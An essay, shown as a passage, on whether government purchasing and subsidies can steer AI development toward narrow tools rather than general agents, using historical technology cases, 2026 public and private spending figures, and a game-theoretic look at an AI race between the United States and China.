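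Government purchasing can also create a product that hardly anyone else would have paid for. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a cheaper telephone for secret conversations. It had five companies compete on designs, and three went on to make the phone, called the STU-III. According to the National Academies, the first commercial products appeared less than three years after the contracts, and the price of secure communication fell from over $10,000 per unit to about $2,000. Secure calls require a secure phone at both ends, so the Defense Department bought several thousand, mostly to lend to its contractors. Unlike with OSI, the government gave companies a definite order and helped supply phones for both ends of the call.

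### When does a purchasing rule work?

A supplier's decision comes down to a rough sum. Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of M on a product, and a share s of that profit comes from public bodies. They would actually refuse a product that broke the rule in a fraction e of their purchases. The feature would also bring in extra profit of V from private customers, and complying costs C a year. The company gains by complying if:

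s × e × M + V > C

Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit, 5 per cent of it from sales to public bodies. If those bodies enforce the rule in a fifth of their purchases, the company risks losing $1 million by ignoring it. If they enforce it in every purchase, the company risks losing $5 million. Neither amount would justify a security programme that costs $10 million a year, unless private customers also want it. But if the feature costs $500,000, even weak enforcement gives the company enough reason to add it.

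The table applies this to the five rules that covered many agencies. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has good figures for most of them.

| Rule | Public share of the market | Cost of complying | How buyers got round it | Private demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Small | Very high | Weakened or waived it | Very little | Few products |
| "C2 by '92" | Small | Moderate | Hard to avoid once most products qualified | Some | Many products, doubtful security |
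| Ada | Large for weapons, small elsewhere | High at first | Ignored the waiver process | Little | Lasted in weapons software |
| OSI | Small | Moderate | Bought it and used TCP/IP | Little | Withdrawn |
| Energy Star | Small | Low | Exemptions, but little reason to want them | Yes, at a low price | Became normal |

A large public share of demand clearly helps, as with weapons software and the STU-III, but Energy Star succeeded without one. When the public share is small, cost and private demand seem to matter most. It helps a great deal if the ordinary version of a product can comply, because the supplier doesn't need a separate product line for the government.

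Exemptions don't necessarily ruin a rule, since Energy Star had them too. They cause more trouble when complying is expensive and the people who grant them can't judge the technical case. The senior officials who handled Ada waivers often lacked the technical knowledge to do so, and the National Research Council therefore suggested replacing the waivers with a review by software experts of each project's whole design, including its choice of language. A rule like technological parsimony, which asks an agency to record why no narrow tool would do, could have the same problem. If the officials who receive these explanations can't assess them, agencies will probably start to reuse a standard one.

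### Where AI differs

Some of the differences favour steering. Many limits on an AI system's autonomy are easy to supply. A company that sells a general agent can offer a version without permission to send emails or make payments. That is much closer to adding a sleep mode than to redesigning an operating system for A1. Narrow products are already competitive in fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting, and private hospitals want good mammography software for the same reasons as public ones. A narrow tool can also be useful even if nobody else buys it, whereas OSI needed other users and Ada needed trained programmers and compatible software.

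A computer company in the 1980s might take three to six years to develop and release a product, and the Orange Book's evaluators still couldn't keep up. Leading AI models now change every few months, so an evaluation that takes a year would be of little use for them, although it could work for a mammography program that stays the same for longer. Agencies might do better to evaluate the permissions and software checks around a model, which need not change with each new version.

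Staff can also get around an AI rule more easily. Network administrators who preferred TCP/IP had to keep the equipment running, but an official who finds the approved tool too limited can open a general chatbot in a browser, often on a personal account, and paste in the case file. The agency would then officially have a narrow system while its staff used a general one for much of their work, and it would have less control over the data than if it had bought the general system itself.

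The largest difference is in what would count as success. The Defense Department mainly needed enough secure computers for its own use, and could have succeeded even if private companies had kept buying insecure ones. Some supporters of tool AI want narrow tools for public services, and a rule could achieve that in a hospital or a benefits office. Others want developers to build fewer general agents for anyone. Neither "C2 by '92" nor Energy Star had a comparable effect, because suppliers met both rules by adding features to products they already sold. The equivalent for AI would be a general agent with an added approval step that other customers could switch off.

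## When has public money changed the direction of a technology?

Most computer companies that complied with "C2 by '92" kept developing the same operating systems. A government changes a technology's direction in a stronger sense when researchers and investors adopt a different approach and stay with it after the public money ends. This has happened several times, and has cost from a few hundred million dollars to around €100 billion.

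### Why a temporary subsidy might be enough

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can run on clean or dirty inputs, such as solar power and coal. Researchers in the model work on whichever input promises more profit. They favour the one with the larger market, because more customers will pay for an improvement, and the one that is already better, because they can build on earlier work. Coal can therefore go on attracting research simply because it attracted research in the past, which economists call path dependence. (The higher price of the scarcer input pulls the other way, but only weakly when the two inputs can easily replace each other.)

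Suppose general AI systems have a quality of 100 and narrow ones 60. A research team's profit is proportional to the quality of the systems it works on, and a year of research improves those systems by 10 per cent. If the government does not intervene, every team works on general systems, which reach 110 after a year while narrow ones stay at 60.

Now the government tops up the profits from narrow systems by slightly more than two thirds. This makes them worth just over 100 to a research team, so all the teams switch. Narrow systems improve by 10 per cent a year and reach 106 after six years, after which they are more profitable without the top-up. The top-up can shrink every year as the gap closes.

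A top-up of 50 per cent would move no teams, because narrow systems would still be worth only 90. Stopping after four years would waste the money, because narrow systems would have reached only 88 and the teams would go back to general ones. If the government waited five years before starting, general systems would be at 161, the top-up would have to start at 168 per cent, and narrow systems would need 11 years to catch up.

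Acemoglu and colleagues get this result, including the high cost of delay, only if the two inputs are good enough substitutes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) uses a related model and also finds a tipping point, after which research stays in the clean sector on its own. Solar power can replace coal power fairly well when the sun is shining. In AI, the substitution condition fails for narrow systems that general agents use, such as weather models, because research on one can then encourage research on the other.

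The example also assumes that the subsidy moves every team to narrow systems. If private investors keep paying for general systems, those also improve by 10 per cent a year, and narrow systems improving at the same rate never catch up. This is probably the biggest difference between the simple theory and AI.

Good evidence supports the idea that researchers follow incentives. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review studies showing that innovation responds to higher fuel and energy prices. It is less clear that buying a product leads to new inventions. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) examined patents and sales links among American manufacturing industries and found no support for demand as a driver of innovation, while new technology seemed to drive further new technology. However,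 patents capture radical inventions better than gradual improvement or wider use, and it doesn't dispute that demand helps with the latter two. An agency might therefore rely on research grants for new inventions and on its purchases to make existing ones cheaper and more reliable.

### Chips for missiles and Apollo

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959 without a government contract to do so. The American armed services were paying for other ways to shrink electronics. The Army backed small stacked modules from RCA, and the Air Force backed a Westinghouse project called "molecular electronics", which was meant to eliminate separate components. Neither approach became the standard.

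The first chips were too expensive for most private customers, but missile and spacecraft designers were willing to pay because every pound mattered and nobody could replace a failed part in flight. From 1962 the Air Force bought chips for the guidance computer of its Minuteman II missile, and NASA bought them for the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton compiled the best-known figures on the years that followed.

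| Year | US production of chips | Share for defence and space | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Over the first four years, these public customers bought about $110 million of chips. By 1968 they were buying more than ever, but private customers were buying even more. The same chips suited both, so as the price fell, companies could sell computer makers the chips they had learned to make for the military.

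The missile purchases seem to have sped up the adoption of chips, which would probably have happened anyway because everyone wants smaller and more reliable electronics. Without the purchases, it might have taken several more years. IBM's System/360, the most important commercial computer family of the decade, came out in 1964 with modules built from separate components because the company didn't think chips were ready. The purchases also worked better than the research contracts in which the services had picked the technology themselves. The missile programme needed a light, reliable computer, and the Air Force could meet that need with an invention it hadn't planned.

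### A submarine reactor on land

Nuclear power is a stronger example of a government changing which technology won. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Today more than four fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel.

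The US Navy chose pressurised-water reactors for its submarines after comparing them with designs cooled by helium and liquid sodium. Hildebrandt (2021) lists what the Navy wanted, including quiet running, resistance to battle shocks, many years between refuellings, and controls simple enough to be "sailor proof". A power company would care more about the price of electricity and hardly at all about noise.

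In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran American nuclear research, authorised a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor based on a design for large naval ships. Some of its advisers worried that a grossly uneconomic first reactor would set back the whole programme. GAO's *Operating Cost and Environmental Radiation Monitoring at the Shippingport Atomic Power Station*, a review by Congress's auditors, put the government's total cost at $596.9 million through 1980. About $225 million of that was technical support for a later experiment with a different kind of reactor core, which leaves roughly $370 million for everything else. The local electricity company, Duquesne Light, spent $25.3 million on construction.

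The AEC wanted to use Shippingport to learn how to build and run such a plant, and had never expected it to compete on price. The plant was a poor bargain as a source of electricity. By mid-1974 the government had earned only $20.3 million from selling steam to Duquesne, and in 1973 the station's electricity cost the company about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 0.58 cents across all the company's plants. But the project produced much of the basic technology of later reactors, including the uranium oxide fuel that practically all water-cooled reactors now use.

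Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this early start decided the outcome. A technology improves as people gain experience with it, so the one people have used most looks like the safest choice and gets used even more. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was entrenched. American manufacturers strengthened its position in the 1960s by selling complete plants at fixed prices that turned out to be far below cost.

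Cowan says experts considered light water inferior to some of its rivals. That's hard to prove, because the rivals never got as much development, and a design often looks better before anyone has run it for twenty years. Still, the story should worry anyone who wants to steer AI. A purchase for one special purpose set the direction of a whole industry, and the officials who made it were not choosing the best civilian reactor. The AEC didn't plan this result either. One of its early five-year plans allotted $80 million to fast breeder reactors, which are meant to produce more fuel than they use, and only $20 million to water reactors other than the pressurised-water project.

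### Solar panels and the German electricity bill

Germany's support for solar power was more deliberate and much more expensive. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at a guaranteed price, which started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 9 for wind power. The guaranteed price for new panels fell each year so that manufacturers had to keep cutting costs. Customers paid for the scheme through their electricity bills, so it was public money only in the sense that the law made people pay.

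German solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to 25 in 2011. In 2010 Germany installed more than two fifths of the solar panels installed worldwide. Economists at the RWI institute in Essen estimated that supporting the panels installed up to 2011 would cost about €100 billion over the life of the guarantees. In 2011 those panels supplied only about 3 per cent of the country's electricity.

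The rest of Germany's money mostly lowered the price of solar panels for everyone else. Panels have become about a fifth cheaper with each doubling of total installed capacity. World capacity rose from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 100 in 2012, more than six doublings. Six cuts of a fifth leave about a quarter of the original price (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and actual prices fell roughly that far. German subsidies caused only part of this fall, since Japan, Spain, Italy and others also subsidised panels, and Chinese manufacturers drove many of the later cost cuts. But for several years, manufacturers expanded mainly to serve the German market.

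In an earlier version of the climate model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that environmental regulation in rich countries alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster, if clean and dirty inputs are good enough substitutes. But the country that pays doesn't necessarily keep the industry. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

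Cheap solar power also didn't end coal use. The world burned far more coal in 2024 than in 2000 because demand for energy grew too. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a carbon tax and research subsidies, but governments found the subsidies much easier to pass. Similarly, a government that successfully funded narrow AI could end up with excellent narrow tools and as many general agents as before.

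### Japan's bet on logic machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The ministry had reason to be confident, because it had helped Japanese companies become dominant in memory chips during the 1970s. Ordinary computers carry out instructions one after another, but the new machines were meant to use many processors at once to draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. People would program them in languages based on formal logic, starting with Prolog.

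MITI spent about 8 billion yen on basic technologies, 22 billion on small and medium-sized subsystems, and nearly 25 billion on a complete prototype, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.5 million, and the number of young engineers employed at around 100.

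The engineers reached their main technical target, a speed of between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist who evaluated the project, reports a measured speed of 150 million. But the applications never got past demonstrations. The computer manufacturers that had lent staff to the project became disenchanted because customers wanted useful programs and hardly anybody outside the field used the language.

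Meanwhile, ordinary computers had caught up. The project's processors quadrupled in speed every three years when running a single sequence of steps, but general-purpose chips and Prolog compilers were also improving very quickly. Van Roy (1995) wrote that building Prolog machines had become less interesting for these reasons, and that work on them had died down since 1990. Manufacturers of general-purpose chips could spread their development costs over millions of customers, while the logic machines had almost no customers.

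The special hardware also limited the use of the software, which many experts admired. At a 1992 workshop to evaluate the project, Shapiro (1992) heard many logic-programming researchers praise it and urge MITI to keep its institute open. Even they seemed to agree that the software had less impact because it ran only on the project's own machines, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. MITI then paid for two more years of work, partly to move the software onto ordinary computers.

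Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a 1992 New York Times article that blames the Japanese ministry for persisting with a technical path that had seemed wise in 1982. By 1992, the article argues, the industry was moving in a different direction, and Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a liability. ARIA, by contrast, dropped its specialised AI team before funding it.

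Some researchers view the project more favourably. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) credits it with advances in parallel computing and with prompting large research programmes in Europe and the United States. According to the newspaper article, the project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. These are real benefits, but they were not MITI's goals for the project.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, often cited as a warning against specialised AI, is a bit loose as a comparison because its specialised machines had a very broad purpose, processing knowledge of every kind. Narrow programs did quite well in Japan at the time. The Japanese company Sekisui estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year with expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, according to Stanford University News Service's account of a 1994 talk by Feigenbaum. The project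 is better evidence against tying public money to one technical method, such as a particular chip or programming language, while everyone else is free to switch.

### Who should choose the technology?

The US Air Force has tested how tightly officials should define the research they pay for. It funds small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). Traditionally, officials set very specific research topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

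Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three officials score each proposal, and the budget determines how many proposals win. A firm just above the cut-off is much like one just below it, so if the winners do better later, the award is probably the reason. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

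Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points; the sample average was about 17 per cent. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and the chance of a patent by 8.9. Winning a competition on a specific topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although the award was about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open one. It appeared only to make the firm more likely to win further SBIR awards, and the statistical evidence for that was weak.

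Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might have explained the results. But Howell and colleagues found similar benefits among 507 firms that had applied for specific topics before trying an open one. Among these firms, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Even within the traditional programme, awards on broader topics led to more patents than awards on narrower ones. Firms often seem to know of useful technologies that officials haven't thought of.

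The estimates are imprecise, and the researchers followed firms only until January 2023. One of the researchers worked for the Air Force. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, complained that an early draft didn't compare the open competitions with the successful traditional programme. The later version makes that comparison, and it includes the unsuccessful applicants, whom most histories of public funding leave out.

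The study measured success by contracts, patents and private investment, which a firm can get by doing what the market already rewards. Steering is supposed to produce systems that companies would not otherwise build, and the study can't show whether open competitions do that. In 2026 an open call for useful AI would attract many proposals for general agents, so the study is not enough reason for officials to stop choosing and let companies propose whatever AI they like.

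A middle course, in which the government chooses the field and firms choose the product, looks more promising. Howell and colleagues point out that the US Department of Energy sets topics such as affordable and reliable solar hardware and software, which are much broader than the Air Force's traditional topics. They add that earlier research found strong benefits from the department's awards. For AI, officials could choose a problem and the limits on what a system may do, and let bidders choose the model. They could, for example, ask for a system that finds tumours in scans but cannot change patient records.

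### The failures that nobody cites

Arguments for public investment often cite chips and solar panels but rarely mention America's attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. According to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, the government spent about $1 billion on it between 1946 and 1961, and it was still at the research stage when it ended. The programme had a committed military customer, plenty of money and 15 years to work, so on paper it looked much like the nuclear submarine programme.

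The fast breeder reactor had even more support. The physicist Cochran cites official figures showing that the federal government spent $682 million on one type from 1969 to 1972. By then, that type received 45 per cent of all federal money for energy research. Commercial breeders never came into wide use in the United States, and Congress ended funding for the main demonstration plant in 1983. Britain supported gas-cooled reactors for decades before building a pressurised water reactor.

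Inferring what makes a programme succeed from the successes alone is risky. Suppose that four famous successes all had a patient military customer. If 16 forgotten failures had one too, then programmes with such a customer succeeded only a fifth of the time. Nobody has a complete list of attempts to redirect technology, so the true success rate is unknown, but it is probably lower than a reader of success stories would guess.

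Comparing successes with similar failures is more useful. The chip makers, submarine builders and solar companies all had an early version that worked and that they could improve in use. The aircraft programme never had a working aeroplane to improve. The Fifth Generation computer project had working machines but no customers who needed them.

### What narrow AI has in 2026

Narrow AI already has working products, such as ECMWF's forecasting model and the mammography program in the Swedish trial. Like the first chips, they suit both private and public customers, and general models can't yet replace them.

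The timing is much worse for AI. The government bought every chip when the chip industry began, and light-water reactors gained their lead before a civilian market existed. General AI already has a large private market and a huge amount of know-how behind it. In terms of the numerical example, a government that starts now has missed the cheapest years, and its subsidy reaches only some of the researchers. It also can't count on general models to stop improving, just as MITI found that it couldn't with general-purpose computers.

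Narrow AI also lacks the steady fall in manufacturing costs that helped chips and solar panels, because a program that reads mammograms costs almost nothing to copy from the start. Larger orders can still spread the cost of development and testing, and they can produce records of mistakes that developers can learn from. These records help most when hospitals share follow-up data on their patients, something solar panel makers never had to arrange.

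Subsidies may also go to the wrong fields. Where narrow systems already lead, as in weather forecasting, developers need little persuasion to build them, and public money mainly makes good products better. A temporary subsidy is unlikely to close the gap in fields where general models are far ahead, such as writing software, and the government could end up paying indefinitely. The best candidates are fields where narrow systems are close to competitive but nobody has paid for the trials or the data, and safety tools that have few private buyers so far. Subsidies could plausibly change what companies build in several such fields, but none of the historical cases gives much reason to think they could turn AI as a whole away from general agents.

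## How much influence does public money have over AI now?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investments in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same figures for Amazon ($220 billion) and Microsoft ($170 billion). The total is several times what Germany committed to solar panels over more than a decade. Governments can't outspend these companies, so a government that wants to influence AI has to pay for things they neglect, or be a customer that suppliers in some field can't do without.

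### Public and private spending in 2026

Capital spending is only a rough measure of private money going into AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65 per cent of the company's capital spending, and the rest included warehouses. Leaving out Amazon's non-cloud spending would lower the four companies' total to about $650 billion. But the total also omits every other company and researchers' salaries. The comparisons below use $730 billion, the middle of the range.

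The White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research in the 2026 financial year, compared with an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion for 2026 after a request for $3.9 billion, so it may well have provided more for AI research than requested too. AI research funding for 2026 is therefore probably closer to the 2025 level.

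The military sums are much larger but less certain. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that link commanders across the armed services. Of this, $46 billion is for an "AI Arsenal", mainly government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres. The Arsenal depends on a separate $350 billion package, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. None of the three committee drafts published by August dealt with the package, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the package was "not going to happen" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending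 bill*, 2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports a senior Democratic senator's view that Congress was out of time. Without the Arsenal, the request is $12.5 billion.

| Public money | Yearly amount | Private capital spending per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| US AI research, 2026 request | $2.8 billion | $260 |
| US AI research, 2025 estimate | $4.2 billion | $170 |
| EU research programmes for AI | About $1.2 billion | $610 |
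| UK plan for AI | About $0.7 billion | $1,000 |
| US military AI, 2027 request without the Arsenal | $12.5 billion | $58 |
| US military AI, 2027 request with the Arsenal | $58.5 billion | $12 |
| Chinese government investment in AI, 2025 estimate | About $56 billion | $13 |

The European Commission puts about €1 billion a year into AI through its main research and digital programmes, and Britain's 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion over about four years. Both figures are approximate and incomplete. The European one, for example, excludes the research budgets of individual EU countries. China publishes no comparable total, but Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government would provide about 400 billion yuan of the country's 600 to 700 billion yuan of AI investment that year. If that is roughly right, the state pays for more than half of China's AI investment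 and so has far more financial influence over its industry than Western governments have over theirs.

Totals for AI contracts are harder to establish, because agencies often buy AI as part of an office-software subscription or a weapon. The table also compares different kinds of spending. A data centre mostly runs products that people already use, while a research grant may pay for an idea that no company would have tried. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital can't replace public investment in basic science. Public research may therefore have more influence than the ratio of 260 to 1 suggests, but at that ratio, adding a few billion dollars to research budgets won't change which systems the industry builds its data centres for.

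The ratio is even smaller if only one field's public funding is counted. Of the $2.8 billion that the White House requested for AI research in 2026, about $0.9 billion was for health agencies and veterans' care, $0.6 billion for defence and $1 billion for the main science agencies. Each of these is less than a seven-hundredth of $730 billion. But a company that sells software to radiologists doesn't compete with Meta for customers, and public money's influence over it depends on how many of its own customers are public bodies.

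By that measure, the state matters much more. Governments pay for about half of American healthcare and about four fifths of British healthcare. The federal government funds roughly 40 per cent of basic research in the United States, and armed forces buy nearly all missiles and armed drones. The sums can be small. England's public breast-screening programme examines about two million women a year. If an AI reading cost £5 each, the programme would spend £10 million a year, about what Amazon invests in half an hour. The programme would still be by far the largest customer for such software in England, and developers hoping to sell there would have to meet its requirements.

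### What the American government funds and buys

American research policy does not favour narrow tools or general agents. The science council's budget document says that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". The priorities it lists include planning and reasoning, which agents need, and collaboration between people and AI. White House guidance (2025) asks agencies to support fundamental research into "novel AI paradigms", which might include either Scientist AI or a new kind of agent.

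President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main programme for AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. He ordered the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, which scientists would use to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The next month, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Genesis Mission therefore pays for both specialised models and general agents that can run them. According to GovExec (2026), the 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for AI across the department, partly for seven AI supercomputers. Scientific American reports that the government has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, while overall federal research funding is set to fall.

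For its own offices, the government has mostly bought general models, at prices that give it little leverage. In August 2025 the agency that negotiates federal purchases got ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency for the first year, and Google's Gemini for even less. The revenue from these deals is negligible, so the companies presumably hope that civil servants will get used to the products and that their agencies will later pay full price. Such offers also make it very hard for suppliers of narrow tools to compete. A small firm with a good program for searching case files can't match a price of $1, and an official comparing bids will find it hard to justify paying more for a product that does less.

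The Pentagon has gone further, offering the latest commercial models to the whole department, about three million people, through its GenAI.mil portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more suppliers joined Google there in August 2026. Even if the department paid $30 a month for every person, it would spend about $1.1 billion a year, or 0.15 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. Suppliers would not want to lose that revenue, but none would redesign its main product to keep it.

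A dispute with Anthropic early in 2026 tested how much leverage the Pentagon has. In 2025 it had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for military work. It then wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it risked losing the contract and other government business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work to other suppliers and was introducing "military-tuned" versions of leading models. The Pentagon didn't get Anthropic to change its terms, but it could find suppliers whose terms suited it better. A civilian agency that wanted stricter limits could also use competition among suppliers,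 but it would still be choosing among general models.

The military also wants to buy many drones. These are narrow systems, but they are hardly tools if a tool leaves decisions to people. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget, and the rest depended on the reconciliation package. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* offers the group an additional $3 billion. Even a few billion dollars could have a large effect on what drone companies build. A government that favoured AI merely for being narrow could count all this spending as a success, even as machines took over more decisions about whom to attack.

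One small budget item fits the case for steering much better. NIST (2026) plans to raise spending on CAISI, its centre for AI standards and testing, from $11 million to $28 million, which is about what Amazon invests in an hour. The official purpose is to promote American AI and its dominance abroad, so this is not a policy of restraint. But CAISI's tests of other companies' models, such as Moonshot's K3, help buyers learn what a system can do even if its developer doesn't want to tell them. Few private customers would pay for tests whose results everybody can use.

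### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's Apply AI strategy, which the European Commission adopted in October 2025, focuses more on particular industries. It draws together about €1 billion from existing programmes to help firms and public bodies adopt AI in fields such as health, energy and farming. It supports centres that use AI for medical screening, as well as frontier models and agents adapted to manufacturing, environmental work and pharmaceuticals. It also encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make important decisions, and public bodies to look favourably on European and open-source products. The strategy therefore steers AI by industry and by where products come from, so an agent built in Europe would fit it at least as well as a narrow tool built in the United States.

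Britain spends public money on both general and narrow AI. Humphrey, a set of programs the government built for civil servants, runs on commercial general models, although some of its parts have narrow jobs, such as sorting replies to public consultations. The health service is running an £11 million trial of AI for breast screening that should include nearly 700,000 women. The trial is a better example of steering because it gives developers evidence they would struggle to collect themselves, and a good result could open up a national market.

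China's AI Plus plan, published by the State Council in August 2025, calls for AI throughout six areas, including science, industry, consumer products and public administration. It aims for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't explain exactly how officials will calculate these shares. The plan favours using AI over building the most advanced model for its own sake, but agents are among the applications it promotes, so it doesn't favour tools over agents.

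Each of these governments tries to influence AI by promoting its own companies, faster adoption or military strength. None seems to use narrowness as a general test for spending. Their aims sometimes lead to narrow products, as with drones and breast screening, but in offices they usually lead to general models, because those are what the largest suppliers sell.

### Would a country that preferred tools fall behind?

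Supporters of general AI often argue that a cautious country would lose to a bold one. General agents already write software, find security flaws and help with AI research, so a small lead might grow quickly. A country that relied on narrow tools could face a rival that had better weapons and could break into its computers. *The Hopium Wars* quotes a version of this argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, deny its rivals the necessary chips, and use the resulting military advantage and a share of the benefits to win other countries over.

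Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* that this is a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the AI system they are racing to build, both countries lose once either builds it. He also points out that countries test medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, without waiting for others to do so, and he expects them to adopt AI safety standards in the same way. Once the United States and China each had such standards, they would have good reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to join.

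An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if one country races to build the most powerful general AI and 20 per cent if both do, because competition makes them careless. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone gains 5 points and the other loses 20. The table gives the average result for the country making the choice.

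| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| Race | −5.5 | −20 |

With these numbers, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do. Both are best off if neither races, and neither could gain by breaking an agreement not to race. But a country that holds back alone gets the worst result. If racing alone were worth more than about 11 points, each country would also be tempted to cheat.

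Tegmark thinks the danger is far greater, which makes an agreement more valuable but doesn't make it safe to hold back alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent whether one country races or both do. If the rival races anyway, holding back gives −92 and racing gives −90, so both choices are dreadful and holding back is slightly worse. One commenter on his post similarly argued that the winning move is "agreement" and that refusing to play isn't enough. Another thought the real dispute was whether to fear losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more will assign a much larger loss to falling behind.

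The comparison with medicines also fits some AI better than others. A country that approves a dangerous drug harms its own patients, so it has a strong reason to be strict. But if it builds an agent that can break into foreign computers, much of the immediate harm falls on foreigners while its government benefits. Governments therefore have a more reliable interest in strict standards for hospital software than for cyberweapons.

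Both arguments are mostly about stopping or slowing the development of general AI. Favoring narrow tools in public spending is a much milder policy. If the American government gave every civilian hospital grant to narrow tools, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could still invest hundreds of billions of dollars in general systems. So the grants would hardly make the world safer from those systems, and they would hardly make the country fall behind. An opponent can't reasonably claim both that the policy is too weak to affect general AI and that it would give China the lead.

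The objection is stronger for the armed forces and cyber defence, where the government is the main user and refusing a general agent could leave it less capable than an enemy. Even there, some of the work Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* would benefit a country whatever its rivals do, for example by making its power stations more secure. He wants a national effort to rewrite existing software so that people can prove it is secure, along with security mechanisms built into AI chips.

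Talk of a race can also lead officials to decide on spending before anyone has examined the alternatives. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that a January 2026 order to make the American military "AI-first" treats the race as a fact without arguing for it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls the US government the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the United States spent about a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. Japan's rival machines turned out to have almost no customers. Officials have thus overestimated a foreign AI programme before, though this doesn't show that China is a harmless competitor now.

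### What would China do?

China's official policy seems to put applications before AGI. The AI Plus targets concern adoption, and in 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to orient AI strongly toward practical uses. This counts against the idea that the Chinese state is spending everything it has on a race to superintelligence. If the United States favored useful tools for factories and hospitals, its approach would resemble part of what China is already doing.

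However, the Chinese companies that supply the models have broader ambitions. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal, and Moonshot's Kimi models are general systems that can act as agents. Applications usually run on such models, so a government that promotes applications can also strengthen general AI. China's emphasis on practical uses may also be partly a response to American export controls, which limit its supply of advanced chips. If China could get all the chips it wanted, its priorities might change. There is little reason to think it would favor narrow systems just because America did.

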